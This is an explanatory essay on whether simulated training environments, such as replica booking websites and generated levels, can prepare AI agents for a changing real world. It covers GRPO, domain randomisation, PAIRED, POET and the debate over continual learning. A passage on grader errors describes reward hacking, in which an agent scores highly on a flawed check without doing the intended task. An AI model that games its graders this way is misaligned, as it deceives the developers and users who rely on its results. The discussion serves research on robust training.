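# Whether training environments can capture a complex and changing real world

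## What a training environment is and where the real world exceeds it

A training environment is an artificial setting in which an AI system acts, sees the results, and receives a score it can learn from. Examples include driving simulators, video games, working copies of websites, and worlds that a neural network generates as the system moves through them. Developers use them because practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) gives the example of a self-driving system, which would risk accidents if it had to learn on public roads. But every environment built so far is simpler than the part of the world it imitates, and it stays as its builders left it while the world changes. It is therefore an open question how well a system trained this way will work in the real world.

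The question matters more than it did a few years ago because environments have become a main part of how the most capable language models are trained. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, trace the trend to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since moved on to office software, web browsing and other everyday computer work. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, which is far less than the largest laboratories spend on computing. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* credits all the improvement between models of one generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training, the phase that follows a model's initial training on a large body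 of text and includes practice in environments. Laboratories publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check this claim, but even a weaker version would mean that current models acquired a good part of their abilities in artificial settings.

### An agent that books lodging

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) presents working replicas of 11 well-known websites on which developers can test and train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. In one task on Staynb, the replica of the rental site Airbnb, a user wants to return to the last place where they stayed in London, provided that it has at least 4.5 stars. The agent has to book it for 12 to 14 December and mention the earlier stay in a message to the landlord.

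Staynb is the *environment*. It determines which actions are possible, what each action changes, and what the agent sees afterwards. The London booking is the *task*, which consists of the instruction and a way of judging the result. One environment can hold hundreds of tasks, though some developers call each task, together with its software, a separate environment.

At every step the agent receives an observation, which can be a screenshot, the full code structure of the page, or the simplified outline that browsers provide for screen readers. The agent can click, type, scroll, drag items and upload files, much as a person would. These observations don't show the whole state of the site at once, so the agent would have to look through the user's past trips to find out which London flat the user means. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from everything it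 has observed so far. Here the policy is a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent can take different routes through the same site on different attempts.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the first page to the score. When the agent says it has finished, a *grader* scores the rollout. For bookings and other actions, the grader in REAL is a short program that compares the changes in the site's stored data with a list of required changes. In the London task, the list would include a reservation for the right flat on the right nights. The score is 1 if every item matches exactly and 0 otherwise. If the task asks for information, such as the price of a flat, a second language model compares the agent's answer with a written marking scheme. Some tasks require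 both an action and an answer, and the agent must then pass both checks.

*Reinforcement learning* uses these scores to change the weights, so that actions become more likely when high scores followed them. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues give its central formula:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here r is the score of one attempt, μ is the group's average score, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the scores spread around that average), and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A, is called the advantage and indicates how much better or worse the attempt did than its group. If the agent tries the London booking eight times and succeeds twice, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about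 −0.58. The update then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Two other terms in the method limit how far a single update can move the policy and keep it close to a reference model.

The method gives every choice within an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful booking as much as the click that completed it. The agent can learn to distinguish the two only over many attempts. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. For this reason, several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

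Developers do not let the agent practise on Airbnb itself because training takes so much repetition. Every success would cost money and take a flat off the market, and no two attempts would start from quite the same situation. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early set of copied websites, gives similar reasons for avoiding live sites: their content changes unpredictably, and they use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. A copy can return to the same starting point thousands of times, but only because its builders have removed much of what makes the real site change.

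### The training goal and the goal in use

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, describe training environments as draws from a probability distribution p. This makes it possible to write down what training aims at. Let π stand for the policy and e for an environment. Let R(π, e) be the average score that the policy earns in that environment, taken over the tasks it contains and over many rollouts of each. The training goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

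J_train(π) = Σₑ p(e) × R(π, e)

Σₑ means "add up over all environments", and p(e) is the share of training in environment e. If the agent spends three quarters of its training on Staynb, where it succeeds 80% of the time, and the rest on a copied airline site, where it succeeds 40% of the time, then J_train is 0.7.

What the user cares about has the same form but a different distribution:

J_use(π, t) = Σₑ q(e; t, π) × R(π, e)

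Here q(e; t, π) is the share of the agent's real work that takes place in environment e at time t when the agent uses policy π. This share depends on t because websites, prices and customs change, and on π because the agent's own presence can change what it encounters. Most real bookings have no grader, so R in this second formula means the score a faultless grader would have given.

The difference between p and q is an example of *distribution shift*, in which the situations a policy is trained on differ from those it is used in. A world in which q changes with t is *non-stationary*. Neither necessarily makes a policy fail. An environment with p(e) = 0 adds nothing to J_train, so training never directly rewards the policy for doing well there, but the policy may do well anyway if what it learned elsewhere carries over. For example, an agent that has learned to read any booking form performs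 almost as well on an unfamiliar one. How often skills carry over has to be measured by experiment because it can't be derived from the formulas alone.

### Four ways of falling short

A copy is inaccurate when it responds to an action differently from the original. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a definition they use to tell generated environments apart. Let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a its next action. An environment assigns a probability, P(o′, y | h, a), to each possible combination of next observation o′ and feedback signal y, such as a score. If two environments agree on all these probabilities, the agent cannot distinguish them, even if their code differs. Staynb can therefore be an accurate copy of Airbnb without using its code, as long as it responds as Airbnb would.

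Copies often fail this test at first. In *WebHarbor*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild real websites and inspected 26 of the copies in a pilot study. They found visual defects in 13, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and broken or shallow functions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers then had the faults repaired, typically over two or three rounds of one to two hours each. The builders deliberately left some inaccuracies by approximating interactive maps or replacing them with static ones. A booking agent trained with a static map would get no practice in dragging the map to find flats near a station. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), whose coding agent works from screenshots, also acknowledge that their copies are not identical to the originals.

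The grader can be inaccurate too. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues (2025) scored agents on REAL with its language-model grader instead of its fixed check of stored data, which they considered less accurate. Grading errors do more damage in training than in a test because the policy adapts to them. If the grader accepted a booking for the wrong nights, reinforcement learning would make wrong bookings more likely. This is a simple form of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. According to Li and colleagues, developers have good methods for checking that an environment runs correctly, but there is much less research on measuring how closely it matches the real thing.

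An accurate copy may still lack situations that occur in reality. Garg and colleagues fixed all prices, availability and displayed messages in their replicas, locked the dates, logged the agent in beforehand and removed CAPTCHAs. The agent on Staynb therefore never sees a price rise between search and payment, loses the last free night to another guest or has to enter a login code, and no landlord reads its message. Builders can add missing situations that they think of. REAL has settings for slow connections and for errors such as a failed ride booking, and about 32% of the 3,518 tasks in WebHarbor require the agent to log in. However, nobody rebuilds a whole commercial site. Wang and colleagues consider that impractical and reconstruct only the pages and functions that a chosen list of tasks requires. Recording a real site and replaying it does not solve this problem, because the agent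 can then explore only as far as the recording and the replay software allow, as Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebAnything*.

Training can also miss a situation that the copy includes. Suppose that Staynb has an accurate cancellation page. A policy that books correctly on the first try earns full marks without opening that page, so it gets no practice in undoing a mistake. If the policy opened the page by chance once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts would include such a visit less than 1% of the time. Even then, the agent could learn from the visit only if it affected the score. Garg and colleagues found agents that lacked this kind of skill when they tested them on their copy of the ride-hailing site Uber. Some agents opened the menu for scheduling a later ride by mistake and could not find their way back, although the site offered one. To give agents practice in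 recovering from mistakes, the developer would have to change the tasks, the starting points or the way the agent explores, since adding more websites would not by itself be enough.

Finally, the world may have changed since the builders copied it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) criticised WebArena for not modelling such changes. WebVoyager, published in 2024, is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. When Wang and colleagues revisited it, changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks outdated. That figure doesn't show how much worse an agent would do on the tasks that still work. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested web agents on interfaces that change over time and found that the agents can be brittle to such changes.

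Much of this change would have happened without AI. Airbnb would still redesign its pages, prices would follow the seasons, and cities would rewrite their rules on short lets. In the formula for the goal in use, this is the part of q that depends on t alone. The rest happens because people use AI agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. A popular booking agent could have subtler effects. The flats it picks most often would fill up, and landlords might begin to write their listings for it. Researchers study the general case, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives, as *performative prediction*.

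The two kinds of change are sometimes hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another collection of tasks on live websites, but sites were already using CAPTCHAs against older kinds of automated programs. The distinction still matters for developers, because rebuilding Staynb every month would keep it roughly in step with ordinary redesigns but would not prepare a new agent for reactions that begin only once that agent is widely used.

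Researchers disagree about how to respond to these shortfalls. Some, including Zhang and colleagues, argue that practice across enough environments with different rules will produce agents that can adapt to rules they have never encountered. Others argue that the world is too large and changes too much for any prepared set of environments to cover, so a system must keep learning in the real world after its release.

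## The case that enough variety in training will do

People who expect variety to be enough propose training a system on so many different versions of the world that the real one no longer stands out. They don't claim that anyone can copy the real world exactly. The idea comes from robotics, where it has a simple mathematical basis.

### Making reality one more draw

Suppose a robot arm has to learn in a simulator to push a box to a mark on a table. How far the box slides depends on friction, which the developer knows only roughly and which changes when the table gets dusty. Under *domain randomisation*, the developer draws a new friction value at random for every rollout, and does the same for the weight of the box, the lighting, the position of the camera and the delay before the motors respond, rather than building in a single measured value for each. A policy that relies on one friction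 value then fails in most rollouts, so training favours policies that work across the whole range. If the ranges are wide enough, the real table is one more draw from the training distribution, so the developer needs to know only the limits between which the true values lie.

A short calculation gives the guarantee behind this. Let s be a situation, described in enough detail to fix how likely the policy is to fail in it, and let f(s) be that probability. Let p(s) be the frequency of the situation in training and q(s) its frequency in reality. Now suppose that no situation is more than C times as frequent in reality as in training, so that q(s) ≤ C × p(s) for every s. Then:

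F_use = Σₛ q(s) × f(s) ≤ Σₛ C × p(s) × f(s) = C × F_train

F_train and F_use are the expected failure rates in training and in reality. If a policy fails 0.1% of the time in training and C is 20, it fails at most 2% of the time in reality. A booking agent would reach that limit if it failed exactly when a site asked for a login code, and if such requests made up 0.1% of situations in training and 2% in reality. If its failures were unrelated to which situations are more common in reality, the real rate would stay near 0.1%.

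The guarantee holds for any policy, however it works inside, but only for situations that occur in training. If p(s) is zero and q(s) is not, no value of C is large enough. If 3% of real situations never occur in training and C is 20 for the rest, the real failure rate could be as high as 5%, with 2% from the familiar situations and 3% from the new ones. More practice on the familiar situations can reduce only the 2%.

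Widening the ranges makes training cover more of reality, but it also weakens the guarantee. If the developer draws friction evenly from a range ten times as wide as the one that contains the real values, each real value is ten times as frequent in reality as in training, and C is 10. If the developer does this independently for six properties, C is a million. A real failure rate of at most 2% would then be guaranteed only if the policy failed no more than once in 50 million training situations. So anyone who expects domain randomisation to work with many properties is also relying on generalisation. A policy that copes with friction values of 0.3 and 0.5 will probably cope with 0.4, even if it has hardly ever met that value. This is plausible for friction, but it is an assumption about how neural networks learn and doesn't follow from the calculation.

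### Policies that work out where they are

A policy can cope with varied friction in two ways. It can use one behaviour that works tolerably at every level of friction, such as pushing the box very slowly. Or it can give the box a small push, measure how far it slides, and adjust the next push accordingly.

A toy example shows how much memory can matter. An agent faces two doors and gets ten tries. In half of the training environments the left door always pays one point and the right door nothing, and in the other half the doors are reversed. An agent that can't remember its earlier tries earns five points on average, whatever it does. An agent with a memory can try the left door, stay with it if it pays and switch if it doesn't. That earns ten points in one kind of environment and nine in the other, or 9.5 on average. Reinforcement learning can find this rule without anyone programming it,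 because the agent's total score is higher when it uses what it saw on the first try.

The case for variety is considerably stronger if agents can learn to work out an environment's rules instead of learning a fixed behaviour. A fixed behaviour works in the real world only if it happens to suit the conditions there. An agent that works out the rules can succeed in an environment unlike any it trained in, as long as it can discover the new rules in a familiar way. Adding environments also changes which kind of policy is easier to learn. A network trained on two booking sites can simply store where each button is, but with a hundred thousand sites it is probably easier to learn how to read any booking form.

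The doors are an easy case, though, because a wrong guess loses one point and reveals everything the agent needs to know. An agent that finds out how a site handles cancellations by paying for a non-refundable flat has learned the rule too late. Adapting helps most where early mistakes do little harm, and experiments are needed to show how well current systems adapt within a session.

### More attempts, more tasks or more worlds

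Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to software agents. They complain that developers use "environment scaling" for several practices, which they separate by what each one adds. *Trajectory scaling* adds more or better attempts at the same tasks, such as another 10,000 rollouts of the London booking on Staynb, the copy of Airbnb. *Task scaling* adds new goals, constraints or starting points on the same site, such as booking for five guests or finishing a half-completed form. *Environment scaling* adds worlds with different rules. One site might hold a flat for ten minutes before payment, while another hides the cleaning fee until the last page or replaces the calendar with a text box.

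On this definition, environment scaling has to produce a world with changed rules in which an agent can act repeatedly. Some methods that appear to create new environments don't meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues classify InfiniteWeb, a website generator, as task scaling because its builders check only that the paths needed for particular tasks work.

The paper also proposes a way to measure whether two environments, e and e′, really differ for an agent:

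d(e, e′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, e), P(z₁…z_H | π, e′) )

Each z records what the agent observes, what it does and what feedback it gets at one step. To apply the formula, a developer picks a set of test policies, Π, and runs each of them for H steps in both environments. D is a measure of how far apart the probability distributions of the resulting records are, and "sup" takes the largest difference across the test policies. If the result is zero, these tests show no difference between the environments.

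The measured distance depends on the test policies. Suppose two sites differ only in their cancellation fees. Test policies that never cancel will give a distance of zero, and adding one that does cancel will give a positive distance. A large distance is harder to interpret than a zero. If two sites differ only in background colour, every observation differs for an agent that works from screenshots, so some choices of D would rate the sites as completely different even though the agent has nothing to learn from the change. A developer could therefore collect environments that are far apart on this measure and still add little useful variety.

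Another measure in the paper avoids part of this problem by comparing scores. It averages the absolute differences between the agent's average score in a home environment and its score in each of the others. If an agent scores 0.8 at home, 1.0 on an easier site and 0.6 on a harder one, the ordinary average of the differences is zero, but this measure gives 0.2. A new background colour that did not affect the agent's score would add nothing.

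Zhang and colleagues want training to maximise the agent's score after it has had some number of steps to adjust, averaged over many environments. The training covers both the policy and the rule by which the agent updates its internal state from experience. That rule can include changes to memory or to the network's weights, so their position allows for learning after release. They claim that developers can teach an agent how to adjust before release, by changing the rules it faces many times under controlled conditions.

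Zhang and colleagues' position paper supports this claim by argument rather than by training agents. They largely agree that adding tasks may bring most of the practical benefit when an agent will always work under the same rules, and they accept that careful human design is often the fastest route to a good environment. Even for a single fixed workplace, however, they recommend generating close variants with different layouts, contents and displays, which is domain randomisation for software.

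### Letting a program build the levels

Nobody can write a hundred thousand environments by hand, so this view depends on programs that generate them. The simplest method is to draw levels at random, but many random levels are trivial and others are impossible. A program that searches for levels on which the agent scores badly does no better, because it can always make a level impossible by walling in the goal.

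*Regret* gives the program a better target. It is the best achievable score on a level minus the score the agent gets. Three mazes with invented scores show how it works:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route with dead ends | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Only the maze with the long route has high regret, and it is also the only one from which the agent has something to learn. The difficulty is that the best achievable score is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues published in 2020, estimates it with a second agent. Training repeats four steps:

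1. A generator, which is itself a neural network, builds a level, for instance by placing walls, a starting point and a goal.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the level.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the antagonist to make this difference larger, and the protagonist to make it smaller.

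The generator gains nothing from levels that are impossible for both agents or easy for both. It gains from levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. Once the protagonist catches up on those, the difference in their performance disappears and the generator has to find a new weakness. The levels therefore tend to become harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone planning their order.

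PAIRED also has a theoretical guarantee that avoids the problem of the million-fold C. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither agent nor the generator could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the protagonist's policy keeps its largest regret on any level as small as possible. If that largest regret is 0.05, the policy falls short of the best achievable score by at most 0.05 on every level the generator can build, however often each level occurs in reality. But training three networks against each other may never reach an equilibrium. PAIRED also treats a solvable level as impossible if neither agent can solve it, so the protagonist can have a weakness that the method never exposes.

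POET, which Rui Wang, Jeff Clune and others published in 2019, keeps a population of levels, each paired with an agent. In the original experiments the agents were two-legged walkers and the levels were obstacle courses. POET starts by training a walker on an easy course. From time to time it makes slightly altered copies of the existing courses, with wider gaps or higher stumps. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and favours those least like earlier courses. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. Some of the resulting courses were so hard that a new walker trained directly on them failed, although POET's own walkers had solved them after practising on other courses.

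In lecture slides, Clune describes this kind of result as a paradox in which trying too hard to solve a difficult problem leads to failure, and ignoring the objective can make success more likely. His example is novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley that rewards an agent for doing something new instead of for getting closer to a goal. In a maze where the direct route to the exit is a dead end, an agent rewarded for approaching the exit gets stuck in the dead end, while one rewarded for reaching new places eventually reaches the exit. If hard problems are generally like this maze, developers can't simply build the environment that matters and train on it. They need many other environments, whose usefulness they can't judge in advance.

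Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, builds a research programme on this idea. He calls the usual approach to AI "manual" because researchers try to discover each building block of intelligence themselves and assume that someone will later combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would learn the building blocks instead. It would search for network designs and learning methods, and generate the environments in which the resulting agents train. The precedent is biological evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence from a varied world and an enormous amount of trial and error. Whether this precedent supports the programme depends on how much luck evolution needed to produce that result.

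### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo approached this question by imagining training as a walk downhill through a landscape. Each point is a possible setting of a network's weights, and its height is the network's error in a given environment. For general intelligence to emerge, generally intelligent networks must lie much lower than narrow ones, and the downhill slope must lead to them instead of ending in a hollow on the way. The *easy paths* hypothesis is that many environments meet both conditions, while the *hard paths* hypothesis is that few do, even among large collections of separate tasks, and that developers would have to find the special features that allow an environment to meet them.

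Ngo considered hard paths a serious possibility because of the field's history. Researchers once expected chess to require general intelligence, and later expected something similar of Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Each time, training produced a system that was excellent at the game and useless elsewhere. Training feedback always concerns performance on particular tasks, and large networks are good at learning exactly what it rewards. Adding tasks helps, but developers can never include everything they would want a general system to do.

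Human evolution shows that an environment can produce general intelligence even though nobody designed it for that purpose, but Ngo argued that it gives little indication of how rare such environments are. Suppose that one in a million planets with life gives rise to general intelligence. Anyone able to ask how common this is must live on one of those planets, and would see the same evidence of success if the figure were one in two.

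Ngo suggested a thought experiment that partly avoids this selection effect. Another species is given as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and its brain then evolves for a hundred million years while its body stays the same. Ngo expected that most species would not reach advanced mathematics or scientific theories, because many live alone and would gain little from language, and others can't handle tools. Humans had large groups, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice, and reaching that level may have required many such traits together. But he noted that some selection effect remains, because other animals share much of our evolutionary history.

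Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He guessed in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that if every animal larger than a lizard died out, lizards would more likely than not evolve into a civilisation capable of space travel in the time left to life on Earth. This doesn't quite contradict Ngo's guess, because Christiano's lizards can evolve new bodies and social habits over hundreds of millions of years, whereas Ngo's animals keep the bodies they have. Both guesses rest only on general knowledge of evolution, and Christiano called the question very hard.

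In reply to Ngo, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, doubted that environments were holding anyone back. Nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator, Gwern argued. Agents did poorly on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, but Gwern did not blame a lack of variation in the levels. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had not even gone through its whole training text once. Ngo answered that running out of environments was a separate question from whether better ones would speed up progress, and that he was thinking mainly of the coming decades. The spending on environments that Barber and Denain describe has since supported Ngo on the narrower question of whether environments are a constraint, because it would make little sense if laboratories still had all the environments they could use. It does not settle whether paths are hard,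 since developers would also pay for environments if almost any good one helped.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, pointed out that evolution has trouble getting language started, because language is of little use to an individual unless others have it too. AI developers don't face this problem, because a system trained on human text gets language from the outset. Ngo accepted this and amended his essay. Byrnes also suspected that GPT-3's limits came from its design, and that a better learning method might reach general intelligence when trained on the same text. Ngo disagreed. He expected future networks to be more powerful in general, but thought that what they learned would still depend largely on what their environment rewarded.

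Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had been sympathetic to hard paths, which were one of his main reasons for expecting general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3's unexpected breadth made him more confident that designing a suitable environment would not be too difficult. Since then, developers have taken models trained mostly to predict text, given them practice on checkable tasks, and obtained systems useful in many kinds of work. This supports his change of mind and is some evidence for easy paths. It is weaker evidence for generated environments, because the text was a record of how people dealt with the real world, and no generator had to invent that variety.

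### Complexity from other agents

Shah's more specific doubt about Clune's programme was that the complexity of the real world had probably been crucial to human evolution and would be very difficult to reproduce in a simulator. One reply in the discussion was that games such as Minecraft show how much a small team can build, and that $10 million to $100 million would pay for a sufficiently complex world. But a world with many blocks and tools doesn't necessarily reward intelligence, and nobody has established how detailed a simulated world would need to be.

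Christiano offers a better reason for optimism. He argues that almost all the complexity that mattered in evolution came from other organisms. Our ancestors had to outwit prey, avoid predators, find allies and notice when someone was cheating them. Anyone who simulates evolution gets this part of the environment without having to design it, because the agents are an environment for each other. As they become more capable, so do their rivals and partners. *Self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, uses the same effect. Programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level this way, starting from only the rules.

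The physical world is also complex, and a faithful simulation of how materials behave would take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano thinks a faithful simulation is unnecessary. Human intelligence did not depend on exactly how stone or wood breaks, so some other complicated set of rules for breaking would have worked about as well. The true details matter only once a species starts building technology that relies on them, and by then it is already intelligent.

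However, agents can challenge each other only through the actions their world offers. Two Go programs can become arbitrarily good rivals without having a reason to negotiate, since they can only place stones. Similarly, Ngo argues that animals without flexible limbs gain little from general tool use, and he expects flexible physical interaction to be hard to simulate. So designers still have to supply a world in which agents can do many different things to and with each other.

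Christiano's argument also concerns how general intelligence could arise, but a developer needs more than that. A household robot, for example, has to know how real glass breaks. If it were trained under invented physics, it would have to learn the real rules after deployment, before it did much damage. The argument therefore fits best with agents that can work out what kind of world they are in. It gives little support to the hope that a fixed behaviour, learned among other agents in an invented world, will happen to suit the real one.

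### What nobody thought to vary

All these methods face the objection that a generator varies only what its designers thought to vary. If a loose cable tugs at the real robot arm and the simulator has no cables, widening the range of friction values won't help. POET can give its walkers higher stumps and wider gaps, but it can't give them ice unless someone has made slipperiness adjustable. The guarantee for PAIRED covers every level the generator can build, but no others.

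Developers can respond by giving the generator fewer limits. A generator that writes environments as computer code can in principle produce any rules that a program can express. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a language model fill these programs with varied content, such as page texts, characters and stories, while the code keeps the rules fixed and checkable. They also recommend *world models*, neural networks that learn from video and other records how a world responds to actions and can then create new worlds from a written description. A world model can pick up regularities that nobody listed, including those involving cables, but it is harder to control and check than code. Even so, a generator that can produce an environment may not produce it often enough to matter. A language model will mostly write rules that resemble those in its training text, and a world model learns from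 recordings of the past.

The better reply is that the agent can handle a factor missing from its training if it has learned to deal with effects of that kind. A tugging cable pushes the arm off course, and so do the random shoves that a developer can easily add to a simulator. An agent trained with such shoves can learn to notice and correct the error, whatever its cause. The designers then have to cover the ways an action can go wrong, which are far fewer than the possible causes. This works when the agent notices the error early enough to correct it, but a booking agent that has paid for a flat on a fraudulent listing may see nothing unusual until the guest arrives and finds there is no booking.

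## The case that learning must continue in the real world

Some researchers doubt that any generator of training environments, however few limits it has, can prepare a system for everything it will meet. They conclude that the system must keep learning in the real world. Their best-known argument is that the world is too large for training to cover.

### A world larger than any agent

The *big world hypothesis* is the claim that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent has to rely on approximations. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed set it out in a short paper in 2024. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed argued in an earlier talk that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Beyond some point more practice doesn't help, because the agent has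 no room to store what it would learn.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton argues that an agent that can't be accurate about everything should keep learning, so that it is accurate about the part of the world it is in now and can readjust when it moves to another. For example, a small booking agent that works for one family this month does best if it uses its limited capacity to learn that family's habits and the sites it uses. If it works for another family next month, most of that knowledge is useless, and the agent needs the capacity to learn about the new family.

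Javed and Sutton argue that ever-faster computers won't solve the problem, because the world also contains all the other computers and agents. If a thousand equally powerful trading programs share a market, each would have to simulate 999 programs as large as itself to predict the market exactly. Making every program ten times as powerful wouldn't help, because each would still have to simulate 999 equally powerful programs.

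Agents rarely need the exact prediction that this answer rules out. A booking agent has to know that landlords usually reply within a day, but it doesn't need a model of any landlord's mind. Even an enormous world may have regularities simple enough for a large network to represent. For example, a single friction value describes how a box slides across a table made of countless atoms. The hypothesis also applies to many problems but not all of them, since a robot arm in a closed factory doesn't face a thousand rivals. How much an agent loses by approximating therefore depends on the task, and can't be determined from the size of the world or the number of other agents alone.

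Sutton and Javed also apply the hypothesis to training environments. In the interview, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the program that generates a world is small, so the world it generates is small too. For instance, he cares what his interviewers are thinking, and he can't learn that from a simulator. Javed adds that people have to decide which artificial data is worth generating. If someone wants a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts must first work out what a useful simulation would contain. A drone that learned from its own flights could discover what matters without their help.

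The interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies had trained mostly in simulation. Javed asked in reply how many engineers that had taken. He assumed that they had built a simulator, found that it differed too much from real roads, corrected it, and repeated this several times. On this account, the overall system did learn from reality, through its engineers. This is a reasonable description of such projects, but it means that the question is how much human work and time continued learning takes, not whether it is possible. The amount of human work is also falling. The coding agents behind WebHarbor rebuilt websites with only a few hours of human repairs for each.

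Neither man objects to simulation itself. Javed accepts any amount of training before release, and he wants agents to practise in simulators that they build from their own experience and correct when a prediction turns out wrong. He objects to the way developers of current models freeze the weights after training.

### Tracking in a world that stays the same

Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that continued learning can help even if the world's rules never change. They compared *converging* algorithms, which make smaller and smaller adjustments until they settle on one answer, with *tracking* algorithms, which keep adjusting their answer to fit what the agent has met recently.

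The Black and White problem is a small example in which an agent wanders at random around a ring of places. Places on one side are black and places on the other are white. The agent can't tell where it is. It has to predict the colour it will see when it looks, and it can store only a single number for how likely black is.

Suppose the ring has 20 places, ten black in a row and then ten white, and the agent looks after every step. A converging algorithm settles on 0.5, because half of the places are black, and its guesses are right half the time. A tracking algorithm raises its number when the agent sees black and lowers it when the agent sees white. If it adjusts quickly enough, it always predicts the last colour seen, which is wrong only when the agent crosses a border between colours. Four of the 20 places lie next to a border, and a step from one of them crosses it half the time, so the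 guess is right in 90% of steps. The tracking agent does better, even though the ring never changes, because its one number describes its current surroundings instead of the whole ring.

Tracking helps in this example because the agent is too small to represent the ring and its next surroundings resemble its last ones. If the agent jumped to a random place at every step, the last colour would not help it predict the next, and tracking would be no better than guessing. If it had enough memory to learn the ring and keep count of its steps, it could be right every time without further learning. According to the big world hypothesis, real agents usually lack the capacity to learn their own worlds this completely.

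Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage in computer Go, even though the rules of Go do not change. A program that can judge positions only approximately can fit its judgement to the kind of position in the current game, rather than to Go as a whole.

However, tracking does not require changes to the weights. In the Black and White problem, the number could be a weight that training keeps adjusting or an entry in the agent's short-term memory. A fixed policy of "predict the last colour you saw" would also be right 90% of the time. So the example supports agents that adapt to where they are, which supporters of varied training also hope to produce. It does not show whether memory is enough for the adaptation that real work requires.

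### When a limited agent should never stop learning

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues tried to define precisely what a test of continued learning should look like. They were dissatisfied with existing tests such as Permuted MNIST. In that test, a network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the experimenters rearrange the pixels in a new way for each task. Such changes are abrupt and unnatural. Making the network larger also soon stops improving its performance on these tests, so they don't represent a small agent in a big world.

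In their definition, an agent carries a state U from one moment to the next. U can hold at most a fixed amount of information, c, about everything the agent has observed, and the agent uses it to predict the next observation. The agent's error is the average gap between its predictions and the best predictions possible from the full history. They then propose two requirements.

Under the first, increasing capacity by a given factor must always cut error by the same proportion. If L(c) is the smallest error that an agent with capacity c can achieve, then L(c) must shrink in proportion to 1/cᵏ for some positive k. With k = 1, ten times the capacity means a tenth of the error, and a hundred times means a hundredth. Kumar and colleagues took this pattern from large language models, whose errors fall in a similar way as developers add computing power. It implies that no finite agent is ever perfect,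 but one can still be good enough for a given task. If a task tolerates a hundredth of the original error, for example, an agent with a hundred times the original capacity can do it when k = 1.

The second requirement is that the best agent of any finite size must never stop learning. In their notation:

lim sup I(Xₜ₊₁; Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ) > 0 as t → ∞

X is the agent's observation, and I measures how much the agent's new state depends on the new observation, given its old state. If the agent stopped absorbing information from its observations, I would fall to zero and stay there.

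The second requirement does not follow from the world being big. Suppose an agent can store a thousand facts, and someone asks it about a million facts in random order, each equally often. It answers 0.1% of the questions correctly. Replacing one stored fact with another would not improve that score, so the agent may as well stop learning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which all of the past is equally informative about the future, but say these cases don't reflect reality. They are probably right about most work. Questions on the same topic tend to come together, as when an agent spends a week on one company's accounts, and the agent can then answer more of them correctly by replacing old facts with relevant ones.

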